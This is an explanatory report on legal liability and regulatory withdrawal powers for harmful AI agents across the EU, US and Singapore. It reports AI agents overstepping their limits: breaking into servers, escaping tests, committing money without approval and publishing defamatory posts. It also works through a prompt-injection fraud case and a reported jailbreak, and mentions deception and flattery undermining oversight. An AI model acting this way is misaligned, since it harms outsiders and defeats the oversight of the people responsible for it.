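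Weil's warning is more persuasive when the people in charge were careful. Suppose a deployer tests its agent thoroughly, limits its permissions and watches its work, but the agent still finds a new way into a stranger's server. Nobody intended the break-in or was careless, and the stranger may be unable to show a product defect. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, the lawyer Donald Hawthorne argues that if reasonable care can't remove the risk to outsiders, companies must consider whether negligence is an adequate framework. California's ban on blaming the AI wouldn't settle this case, because the deployer's defence would be that it took proper care.

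For most commercial agents, a court may have to divide responsibility between the company that built the model and the business that used it. Several members of Congress have proposed new liability rules for developers.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive will make some of these cases easier for consumers. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software as a product, whether people install it or use it over the internet, and treats the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. Earlier products remain under a 1985 directive, whose application to software was disputed. There may be disputes about which directive applies to hosted models that developers keep updating.

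The injured person still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but doesn't have to prove fault. If she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence that it holds, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court must then presume that the product was defective if any of the following applies:

- the defendant fails to disclose the evidence;
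- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage;
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary or reasonably foreseeable use.

Once a defect is established, the court presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the claimant needs to show only that a defect, a causal link or both are likely, and the court then presumes them. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

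Suppose the gym member lived in France and the agent's messages caused her to develop depression, which a doctor diagnosed. She could claim against the software firm as the agent's manufacturer without identifying the model. The firm would have to hand over relevant logs and settings. If it had never recorded which model wrote which message, it might have nothing to disclose on that point, but the rule on excessive difficulty could still help her.

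She could also claim against the model's developer as the maker of a defective component, but she would have to know which model was involved. The developer could avoid liability by showing that the fault lay in the firm's design of the agent or in the instructions the firm gave the developer. If both companies were liable, she could recover the full amount from either and leave them to divide the cost.

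Only individuals can claim under the directive, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not use it. Individuals can claim only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property or loss of data, and not for ordinary distress or purely financial loss. Property and data used only for work are also excluded. A manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service, which might well protect the developer of an unreleased prototype.

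Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside any commercial activity. A company that builds an exempt model into a commercial agent is still liable for the agent as a whole. An injured person can therefore sue that company even if she can't sue whoever released the weights.

The AI Liability Directive would have made it easier to bring claims for some of the harms that the new rules leave out. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 for claims based on fault, including claims by businesses and victims of discrimination. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. In some cases, they could also have presumed that a defendant's fault caused an AI system's output, or its failure to produce one.

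In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal, saying it saw "no foreseeable agreement" between the EU's lawmakers. Critics thought the proposal was unnecessary alongside the AI Act and the new product rules. Axel Voss, who led the European Parliament's work on it, opposed the withdrawal. Without the proposed rules, a European business whose servers an agent breaks into has to rely on its own country's law, and the burden of proving fault may differ between countries.

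## Which liability rules have been proposed for agents?

Scholars and lawmakers have proposed new rules for losses that existing law may leave uncompensated, but they disagree about who should pay and whether being careful should affect liability.

An invented case helps to compare the proposals. An accounting firm uses an agent to keep its clients' payment details up to date. The firm bought the agent from the company that trained and hosts the agent's model, and lets it read the web, edit records and send emails without approval. The agent reads a web page where a thief has hidden a message saying that one of the firm's clients, a flour mill, has changed banks. The agent emails the new account number to the mill's customers. One of them, a bakery that has never dealt with the accounting firm, pays $40,000 to the thief, who disappears.

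### Who could have prevented the loss most cheaply?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that whoever could have avoided an accident most cheaply should generally bear its cost. That party then has a reason to take every precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents.

If the chance of such a fraud is 1% a year, the expected loss is $400 a year. The accounting firm could prevent nearly all the risk by confirming every change of bank details by phone, which would cost $100 a year. The developer could instead halve the risk by training the model to resist hidden instructions, which would cost $20 million a year, or $40 for each of 500,000 similar customers. After costs, the phone calls save $300 a year and the training saves $160, so on these figures the firm should bear the loss.

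If the figures were different, the developer should bear the loss instead. Gabison and Xian explain that users often can't tell whether an agent has a defect, and couldn't correct it if they did. But developers can't predict how customers will use their agents, so they may not want to take on risks they can't estimate. Gabison and Xian draw on the economist Ronald Coase, who showed that if the law is clear about who initially bears a cost, people who can bargain easily will shift it to whoever handles it best. For example, a developer might offer a discount to firms that promise to make the phone calls and to cover the losses if they don't.

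The bakery has no part in that bargain, and a small firm usually has to accept a developer's terms as they stand. The Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group, has published a model bill that would void contracts in which a developer of the most advanced AI models passes its liability to other businesses. This would protect small firms but could also prevent sensible bargains like the discount.

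Calabresi's argument also assumes that the party who should pay can pay. If the accounting firm has only $5,000, its expected cost from the fraud is $50 a year, so it has no financial reason to spend $100 on phone calls. Making the developer liable would then work better, even though its precaution is less efficient.

Very large losses create the same problem for developers. A company worth $50 billion has as much to lose from a $50 billion accident as from a $1 trillion one, because either would bankrupt it.

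Liability rules are even harder to design for open-weight models. Before release, the developer may be the only party that can make the model safer at little expense or decide not to publish it. Afterwards, it can't monitor users, correct the copies on their computers or charge them a price that covers future claims. Suing criminals who misuse the model is often pointless, because they are hard to find and seldom able to pay. The Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, told US senators that existing law would do too little to deter malicious misuse. Holding the developer liable would give victims someone to sue, but it might end many open releases, including harmless ones.

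### Strict liability for developers

Gabriel Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes strict liability for developers of advanced AI. Courts would treat training and deploying such AI as an abnormally dangerous activity, a legal category that includes blasting with explosives.

He argues that negligence law is too weak because it makes developers liable only if they neglected a precaution that a court can identify. Nobody yet knows how to make an advanced model reliably safe, so a developer could follow the best current practice and still put strangers at serious risk. If the developer had to pay for any resulting harm anyway, it would have a reason to look for better precautions or delay a release. At a Senate hearing in September 2026, Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, also urged Congress to adopt strict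 liability for AI developers, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

A claimant would have to identify the model and show that it contributed to the harm, but wouldn't have to find out what went wrong in training. This makes model attribution more important than it is under most other rules.

The main problem with always making the developer pay is that deployers may become careless. Developers could respond by requiring precautions in their contracts or recovering part of the cost from a careless deployer. Neither works well if the deployer is insolvent. The Future of Life Institute's ban might also restrict some of those contracts.

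Weil suggests punitive damages after near misses to account for the risk of losses too large for any company to pay. Suppose a model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion loss, of which its developer could pay only $50 billion. The developer would escape the other $950 billion, an expected cost of $9.5 million. If the model also has a 1 in 100 chance of a smaller failure of the same kind, courts could add the missing $9.5 million to the developer's expected cost by awarding $950 million in punitive damages for that failure, on top of compensation.

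Courts would struggle to estimate such probabilities. The US Supreme Court has also said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation will satisfy the Constitution. If the smaller failure did $10 million of damage, this award would be 95 times the compensation. Congress could give developers fair warning, one of the Court's concerns, by writing the method into a statute, but the award might still be too large.

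### Judging agents that have no intentions

Many legal rules depend on what a person knew or intended. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, law professors at Yale, worry that companies could avoid these rules by giving tasks to AI agents, which in their view have no intentions. Their article *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024) recommends objective standards instead. A court could ask whether the people who designed and used the agent took reasonable steps to reduce its risks. Or the court could treat the agent as if it had intended the foreseeable results of its actions, and hold the people behind it responsible.

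Under either approach, the court does not have to consider what went on inside the model. The claimant has to show what the agent did, who designed or used it, and which risks they could have foreseen. A company that replaced a clerk with an agent would owe the public at least as much care as before.

Reasonable care is hard to define for a technology that changes every few months, and a deployer that met the standard would owe nothing even if its agent caused harm. Treating the agent as if it had intentions could close that gap, but this would be a legal fiction. The fiction is easier to defend when a company has to pay compensation than when a person might go to prison for an intention nobody had, so a legislature could limit it to civil claims.

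### Treating the deployer as an employer

*Governing AI Agents* (2025), by the legal scholar Noam Kolt, compares AI agents with people who act for others, such as employees and estate agents. These people often know more than the person they work for, have some freedom in how they do the job, and may not serve that person's interests. The usual protections are rewards for good work, monitoring, and the threat of dismissal or a lawsuit. Kolt doubts these will work on AI agents, which can act too fast and too opaquely for people to follow. He therefore wants to combine liability rules with technical measures that let outsiders see which agents are operating and what they do.

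Gabison and Xian apply the comparison to a deployer's liability. A deployer could be liable for negligent selection if it chose an agent without checking that the agent suited the task, and for negligent supervision if it failed to monitor the agent. If the agent chose other agents to do parts of the task and chose badly, the deployer's fault would more likely count as negligent supervision than negligent selection. If the deployer had enough control over how the agent worked, a court could also hold it vicariously liable for the agent's wrongs, as an employer is for an employee's.

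Under these rules, an investigator needs to find the deployer but often doesn't need to identify the model. However, supervision is difficult when the agent works faster than its supervisor or produces false reports. Gabison and Xian list flattery and deception among the behaviours that could make oversight unreliable. A small accounting firm can limit what an agent may do without understanding how it works, so it seems fair to hold the firm responsible for the permissions it chooses. It would be less fair to blame the firm for missing a flaw that the developer's own tests had missed.

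### The Reasonable Agent Standard

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes to judge an agent by the design of its approvals and controls, because judges and juries rarely have the expertise to decide whether a model's output was reasonable. His Reasonable Agent Standard has four requirements:

- before an action that is irreversible, affects outsiders, costs a significant sum or has legal consequences, the agent describes the action and gets a person's approval;
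- when someone may rely on the agent's advice, the agent shows its sources and how uncertain the advice is;
- during a long task, the system periodically checks that the agent is still pursuing the user's goal;
- whoever controls the logging keeps tamper-evident records of prompts, tool calls, approvals and permissions.

One of Yao's examples is Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Heyneman said he couldn't pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. Under Yao's standard, the product should have asked for his approval before making a commitment of that size. Some coding agents already ask for approval before they run commands or change files, but these prompts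 are triggered by technical risks, so they may not appear before an agent agrees to a contract or publishes a defamatory post.

Yao would use the agent's log to decide which legal rule applies. If the agent chose a harmful way of pursuing the user's goal, he compares the user to a client who hires an independent contractor and usually isn't liable for the contractor's methods. Responsibility would then move towards the developer or deployer that gave the agent its powers. If the agent switched to a goal nobody had given it, the user would not be liable and the developer would be strictly liable for a defective design.

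The comparison with a contractor is weak because a human contractor would normally pay for their own carelessness, but an AI agent has no money. Someone else has to pay, and contractor law alone doesn't determine whether that should be the developer or the deployer. Yao decides between them by asking who designed or controlled the missing safeguard.

A user could also agree to let the agent work without approvals. Yao would reduce the user's claim if the choice was informed and specific, but a general permission to "send replies autonomously" would not excuse a product that invented accusations against a third party. In the OpenClaw case, an agent published a post attacking a software maintainer. Its deployer, who later came forward, had reportedly given it broad freedom to write and publish, and hadn't reviewed the post. The deployer's liability would depend on how much freedom they had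 knowingly given the agent and whether they had ignored warning signs.

The standard is easier to check than most other proposals, and investigators don't have to prove that the model's training caused the harm. But people who see an approval request every few minutes may start clicking "yes" without reading, so a product could have all four features and still be dangerous. Yao accepts that this needs testing. He also expects that the company most likely to face a claim will often control the log, and he would let courts draw conclusions against that company if records are missing.

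### Sharing the loss by control

In much of the earlier research that Nguyen and colleagues review, liability depends on each party's degree of control or involvement. The Future of Life Institute's model bill takes this approach. It would make developers, distributors and deployers jointly and severally liable, so a victim could recover the full amount from any of them. They would then divide the cost according to how much each contributed to the harm.

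Dividing liability among companies seems fairest when several of them made mistakes, but it requires the most evidence, and the shares still depend on the choice of formula. Under joint liability, the victim doesn't have to wait while the companies argue over their shares, but a rich company may have to pay for a poor one's mistakes.

Nguyen and colleagues point out that sometimes no available party is in a position to answer for what happened. Dividing liability by how much control each party had gives little guidance when an agent has acted in a way nobody foresaw. The model bill partly deals with this by treating the developer as the manufacturer unless someone else has altered the model substantially and unforeseeably. Users often strip safeguards out of open-weight models, so courts would probably have to decide whether a developer should foresee this.

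### Who would pay the bakery?

The four rules below lead to quite different results. The table assumes each rule covers purely financial loss, though American negligence law often doesn't.

| Rule | Who pays the $40,000 | Evidence the bakery needs |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability for developers | The developer | Which model the agent ran on, and that its output led to the payment |
| Vicarious liability for deployers | The accounting firm | That the agent was doing the firm's work, and that an employee who sent the same email would have been careless |
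| Reasonable Agent Standard | The developer, if the product had no approval step for new bank details; the firm too, if it knowingly switched the step off | The product's design, the firm's permission settings and the log |
| Shared liability | Either company at first; they then divide the cost | That both contributed; their exact shares can wait |

Under shared liability, if a court decided that the firm was 60% responsible and the developer 40%, the firm would pay $24,000 and the developer $16,000. But if the firm were bankrupt, the developer would have to pay the full $40,000. Under vicarious liability, a bakery owned by a client of the bankrupt firm might recover nothing.

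The bakery may also have been careless. If businesses normally phone a supplier before they pay into a new account, a court could reduce the bakery's compensation under any of these rules. The thief remains liable, but the bakery is unlikely to recover anything from them unless the police find the money.

If a separate software company had built the agent and chosen its model, only strict liability would require the bakery to identify the model's developer before recovering any damages. Vicarious liability would work as before, and the bakery could sue the software company under the other two rules.

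### Compulsory insurance

Many countries require drivers to have insurance so that victims can collect even from a driver with no savings. Weil wants a similar requirement for developers of dangerous AI, and other scholars have proposed compulsory insurance or compensation funds for autonomous systems more generally. The insurer or fund would need to know which policyholder was involved, but not which model, unless the policy depended on the model.

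Insurers could also reward care. Yao suggests lower premiums for agents that meet his standard, and an insurer could refuse to cover an agent that sends payments without approval. However, an insured company may take less care because the insurer pays for its mistakes. Yao therefore treats insurance as an addition to liability rules, since it determines who pays for a loss but not who should have prevented it.

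Pricing is a bigger obstacle, because many agents depend on the same few models. Suppose 10,000 deployers each have a 0.1% yearly chance of a $1 million loss. If the losses are independent, an insurer can expect about ten claims a year, costing $10 million. If one fault in a shared model would cause all the losses at once, the insurer instead has a 0.1% chance each year of owing $10 billion. The average yearly cost is the same, but few insurers could pay $10 billion in a single year.

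Munich Re's subsidiary HSB introduced AI liability insurance for small businesses in March 2026, so ordinary risks seem insurable. But some insurers have begun to exclude generative AI from their general policies. For the largest losses, a government could model its rules on those for American nuclear reactors. Reactor operators must buy private insurance and contribute to a shared fund if an accident costs more than that insurance covers. Together, the insurance and the fund cover roughly $16 billion, which is far too little for some of the catastrophes that worry Weil.

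### Could the agent itself be liable?

A more radical proposal would make an agent a legal person, able to own money, sign contracts and be sued. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider the status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots. Supporters saw this as a way to compensate victims when nobody could trace a robot's decision to a human mistake. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein instead argue that advanced AI systems with property and enforceable contracts would have something to lose from conflict with people, and so a reason to cooperate.

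Salib and Goldstein's argument depends on AI systems that pursue lasting goals of their own. If such systems exist, the prospect of losing property might influence them, whereas a fine can't influence today's agents in that way. The argument is much less useful to a victim of the accounting agent, which has no savings and no long-term plan.

In 2017, the European Parliament suggested considering legal personhood for the most sophisticated robots, which would make them liable for damage they cause. More than 150 experts opposed the idea in an open letter, and in 2020 the Parliament concluded that AI systems didn't need legal personhood. One danger is that companies would use agents as shields against liability. A business could give an agent $10,000 and a risky task, then keep the profits. If the agent caused a bakery $40,000 in losses, the bakery would be left $30,000 short. Compulsory capital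 or insurance could cover the shortfall, but people would still be paying for it.

It is also unclear what the legal person would be. The same weights can run in thousands of agents at once, and one agent can quickly switch models. A claimant would have to decide whether to sue the weights, the running program or the account, and a developer could copy or delete any of them. *How to Count AIs* proposes that agents do business through registered companies, which claimants can already sue. This would avoid much of the problem.

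Legislators have mostly opposed legal personhood for AI. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against it, and the Future of Life Institute's bill would bar models from being legal persons and rule out the defence that a model acted "on its own".

### What is law, and what is still a draft

None of the US federal proposals below is law as of December 2026. Any bill that Congress hasn't passed by 3 January 2027, when its current term ends, will lapse unless someone introduces it again.

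| Proposal | Main rule | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Product liability for AI developers, and for some deployers | Bill introduced in the Senate in 2025 |
| RISE Act | Conditional immunity for developers when professionals use their AI | Bill introduced in the Senate in 2025 |
| Trump America AI Act | Duty on developers and deployers to prevent foreseeable harm | Discussion draft, March 2026 |
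| AI Agent Accountability Act | Civil and criminal liability when agents hack computers | Bill announced on 1 October 2026 |
| CLAIM Act | Strict liability for developers | Discussion draft, October 2026 |
| Senate leaders' proposal | Duty on developers of the most capable models to prevent catastrophes | In negotiation, with no published text by mid-September 2026 |
| Singapore's framework for agents | Limits, approvals and clear responsibilities | Voluntary guidance since January 2026 |

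The AI LEAD Act would settle the dispute over whether software is a product. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, the federal attorney general, state attorneys general and private parties could all sue developers, for example over a defective design or a failure to warn. Claimants would have four years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause. National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025) explains that deployers could also be liable if they misused a system or changed it without authorisation, but could seek dismissal if the developer was available and solvent. This is a practical way to handle an insolvent developer, though it gives victims a reason to identify the developer early.

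According to Congress.wiki, the RISE Act would make developers immune from civil claims over errors when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, used their product to serve a client. Developers would first have to publish the product's known limitations and failures, and they would lose the immunity if they acted recklessly or committed deliberate misconduct. The idea is that a professional who knows the risks is best placed to check the output. This makes sense when a lawyer reads a draft before sending it, but less sense when an agent sends the document before the lawyer can check it.

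The debate in autumn 2026 was mainly about hacking. On 30 September, several senators from both parties called for the makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, then announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes the act as already introduced, but Hawley's press release, carried by Targeted News Service, describes it only as announced.

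The US Senate bill described in a Taiwanese news report, *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law. An agent's operator would be liable if it knew the agent would recklessly cause damage by hacking. A developer would be liable if it failed to take reasonable precautions against hacking and knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack.

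The words "should have known" would remove much of the difficulty of proving intent. In a case like the July 2026 attack, a developer that was testing its agents' hacking skills could hardly deny knowing about them, so the dispute would be about its precautions. But they could also expose an engineer to criminal charges for a careless mistake, which criminal law usually doesn't punish. Congress could keep the "should have known" test for compensation and require recklessness for a conviction.

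A week later Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the CLAIM Act (Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct). Stanciuc reports that it would hold developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care, which makes it the closest of these drafts to Weil's proposal. Wu (2026) adds in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the act would make it easier for third parties, such as the bakery, to sue.

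Two other proposals rely on a duty of care. The Trump America AI Act would apply the duty to both developers and deployers. It would override some state AI laws but let states give people greater protection, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). The Senate leaders' proposal, which John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar are negotiating, would cover only the most capable models and catastrophic risks, so the bakery's $40,000 would be far too small to qualify. The proposal would also override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

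A bill from Democratic senator Mark Warner would create a federal registry of trusted agents and require agents to act somewhat like fiduciaries, people such as trustees who must put a client's interests first, according to CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*. This duty of loyalty would help someone whose own shopping agent secretly worked for a retailer. It would help the bakery less, because the accounting agent was never working for it.

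The White House has so far preferred promises from AI executives to new liability rules. On 29 September, executives signed a commitment to safety values that includes controls and audits, and President Trump called it "morally binding", Roll Call reported. The commitment doesn't give an injured person a new right to sue.

Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) isn't binding either. The Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, published it in January and said it would update the document. Under the framework, humans remain accountable for agents. It advises organisations to choose suitable tasks, limit an agent's tools and data, decide in advance which actions need a person's approval, test and monitor agents, and train the people who use them.

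The framework's advice overlaps a good deal with Yao's requirements, but it creates no new right to compensation. If the accounting firm were in Singapore, the bakery could still cite the framework in a lawsuit as evidence that a careful business would have required approval before its agent sent out new bank details.

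## Who can restrict or withdraw a model, and does it work?

Even if the bakery recovers its $40,000, the accounting firm's agent can keep running the same model. The developer can withdraw that model at any time, and a host can stop offering it. If neither wants to, somebody has to turn to a court or a public authority, whose powers are very different in the EU and the US.

### What the EU AI Act requires of companies

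The EU AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, has separate rules for models and systems. A language model such as GPT is a "general-purpose AI model", while an agent that runs on it is an "AI system". The European Commission supervises the models through its AI Office, and national authorities supervise most of the systems.

The EU's AI Act requires every developer that supplies a general-purpose model in the EU to document it and give certain information to companies that build on it. Article 55, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce the risks, keep the model secure, and report serious incidents without undue delay. The Act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt from some duties unless the model has systemic risk,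 according to the law firm BCLP.

Article 3 of the EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. A break-in at a software company may or may not qualify. The Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, explicitly covers serious cybersecurity breaches and gives developers five days to make a first report. Filing a report isn't an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* points out.

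The system still depends on developers reporting themselves. In May 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. According to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file the report the Act required.

Deployers have fewer duties, and most apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications. The deployer of such a system must follow the developer's instructions, assign a competent person to oversee it, and keep its logs for at least six months. If the system seems dangerous, the deployer must stop using it and alert the authorities. These rules were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed most of them to December 2027.

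The gym's agent probably wouldn't count as high-risk, though its messages might break the Act's ban on manipulation that causes significant harm. If a national authority finds that a dangerous system breaks the Act, it can order the responsible company to correct, withdraw or recall that system within 15 working days at most. Everyone else could still use the underlying model.

### When the Commission can demand a withdrawal

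Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. Its main powers come from four articles:

| Article | What the Commission can do | When |
|---|---|---|
| Article 91 | Request documents and information | To check whether the developer complies |
| Article 92 | Evaluate the model, with access to it | If the information is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk |
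| Article 93 | Request compliance, risk reduction, restriction, withdrawal or recall | Where "necessary and appropriate" |
| Article 101 | Impose a fine | If the developer intentionally or negligently breaks the rules or ignores a request |

Under Article 93, the Commission can request measures to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". The text sets no such condition for a withdrawal or recall, even though these are much harsher. But EU law requires official measures to be proportionate, so a developer could object to a withdrawal or recall if a smaller change would solve the problem.

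A developer that ignores a "request" risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) puts the maximum for Alphabet, Google's parent company, at more than €9 billion. However, the Act doesn't give the Commission itself any way to switch off a model.

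The AI Office may begin with a "structured dialogue". If the developer offers commitments that would deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and take no further action. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755, which took effect in August, adds a faster procedure for emergencies. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It needs only evidence that at first sight shows a breach of the Act (a prima facie finding).

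The same regulation would let the Commission's evaluators see much more than the outside investigators of the July attack could. The evaluators can demand a model's weights, access to its servers, and any access the developer's employees have. They can also require the developer to turn off logging that would show what they were testing.

It is less certain whether the European Commission can use these powers well. Christoph describes the unit that oversees the riskiest models as small, and cites a report recommending at least 160 staff for this work by 2030. The Commission says it prefers to start with informal technical discussions and use its formal powers only if those aren't enough.

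### Does the Act cover models that are still in testing?

Incidents during developers' own experiments are the first serious test of these powers. One was OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic also disclosed that a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to three organisations during testing, and in September Google reported that a Gemini model had got into the systems of three companies.

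OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office considered them insufficient and sent formal requests for information (Euronews, cited in Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies and could open them in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

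The companies' best defence may be Article 2(8), which excludes research, testing and development "prior to" a model being placed on the market or put into service. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that the exclusion ends once a company starts using a model internally, although it says some uncertainties remain. The Commission told Soares that the duties to assess and reduce systemic risks last from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. But the legal researcher Gianmarco Gori told her that experts disagree on how the AI Office's powers apply to unreleased models, because the Act mainly regulates products.

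The exclusion has an exception for "testing in real-world conditions". Article 3 defines such testing as a deliberate exercise outside a laboratory to gather data on a system's intended purpose. An accidental escape from a simulated test doesn't fit that definition well, even if the agents reach the internet and attack a real company.

The exclusion would affect the two models in the July attack differently. GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale, so OpenAI could hardly argue that its tests took place before the model reached the market, assuming it sold Sol in the EU. The prototype fits the exclusion much better, and because it was never on the market, a withdrawal order would have had no effect. The Commission could therefore have more power over Sol, even though Sol played the smaller part in the attack.

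OpenAI might also object that the attack happened three weeks before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect. That would be a better argument against a fine for past conduct than against a measure to prevent future attacks.

### What US courts and the FTC can order

An American court can restrict or stop the use of a model by granting an injunction. The plaintiff normally has to show a threat of harm that money couldn't repair, and the judge weighs the hardship to both sides and the public interest. A judge could order a particular model withdrawn if nothing milder would work. A federal injunction binds only the defendant, its employees and people who knowingly act with it, so it wouldn't apply to a stranger who had already downloaded the weights.

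The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has made several companies delete models. Its usual reason was that the company had obtained the training data improperly:

- In 2021, the photo app company Everalbum agreed to delete facial recognition models that it had developed with users' photos. The FTC said the company had misled users about facial recognition and kept photos after people deactivated their accounts.
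- In 2022, the company formerly called Weight Watchers agreed to pay $1.5 million and destroy algorithms derived from children's data, which it had collected without proper parental consent.
- In 2023, the pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted a five-year ban on using facial recognition for surveillance. It also had to delete the images it had collected and the models derived from them.

Of the three cases, Rite Aid's most closely resembles one involving a harmful agent. The chain's system wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters, and the FTC objected that Rite Aid had failed to take reasonable precautions. All three companies settled, and each model served a narrow purpose. Deleting a general language model with millions of users would be a much bigger step, and a court might well ask why better safeguards weren't enough.

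### What the California and New York laws allow

California's frontier-AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, report certain incidents to the state within 15 days, and protect employees who raise concerns. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but the law doesn't give the state power to withdraw a model. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to shut a model down fully. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

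Under SB 53, a loss of control is also reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury, so an attack that only copied data, like the one in July, wouldn't count. It might qualify under another category, which covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

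New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version the legislature first passed would have banned releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed the ban. Both laws can help a state learn about a dangerous model, but the state would need another law to remove the model.

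### The US order against Fable and Mythos

The clearest official action against named models used export controls. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to them, including its own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The department uses this type of letter to notify one company that export controls apply to a particular item, and the letter takes effect without public rule-making. It had used one in 2022 to restrict Nvidia's chip sales to China.

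The Trump administration gave Anthropic 90 minutes to comply with an order freezing its top AI models, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). The newspaper's sources said the order followed a report by Amazon researchers about a possible "jailbreak", a way to get round Fable's safeguards and obtain information about software security flaws.

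The government hasn't published the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes, so outsiders can't judge its evidence. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says the letter gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic had reviewed a demonstration of the technique and found that it revealed only a few minor, known flaws, which it said other public models could find without a jailbreak. If that is right, suspending Fable would have done little to stop attackers from finding them.

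The order applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic disabled both models for everyone to be sure of complying. A restriction on some users can therefore become a complete shutdown if the host cannot quickly tell who its users are.

According to UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency, Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent and fair process with technical evidence. By the end of June, the Commerce Department had authorised release to specific trusted partners. Anthropic has since put a later version, Fable 5.2, on general sale.

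### How other removals worked out

Governments and developers have removed models or chatbots for several other reasons:

| What went offline | Who decided | What triggered it | Did it come back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Data protection authority | A leak of users' data, missing age checks and doubts about the legality of the training data | Yes, after four weeks |
| An update to GPT-4o, April 2025 | OpenAI | Complaints that it flattered users and endorsed bad ideas | No, OpenAI went back to an earlier version |
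| Grok in Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines, January 2026 | National authorities | Users' sexualised images of real people, including children | Yes, within about three weeks |

The Italian authority restricted the ChatGPT service rather than the model behind it. While ChatGPT was unavailable, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which also ran on an OpenAI model, remained available in Italy. The authority let ChatGPT return after OpenAI explained its use of personal data more clearly, gave people a way to object, and added an age check.

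The block also disrupted people's work, at least briefly. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky compared software developers in Italy with those in other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days after the block and then recovered. At the same time, Italians used tools that get round internet blocks much more, which probably explains part of the recovery.

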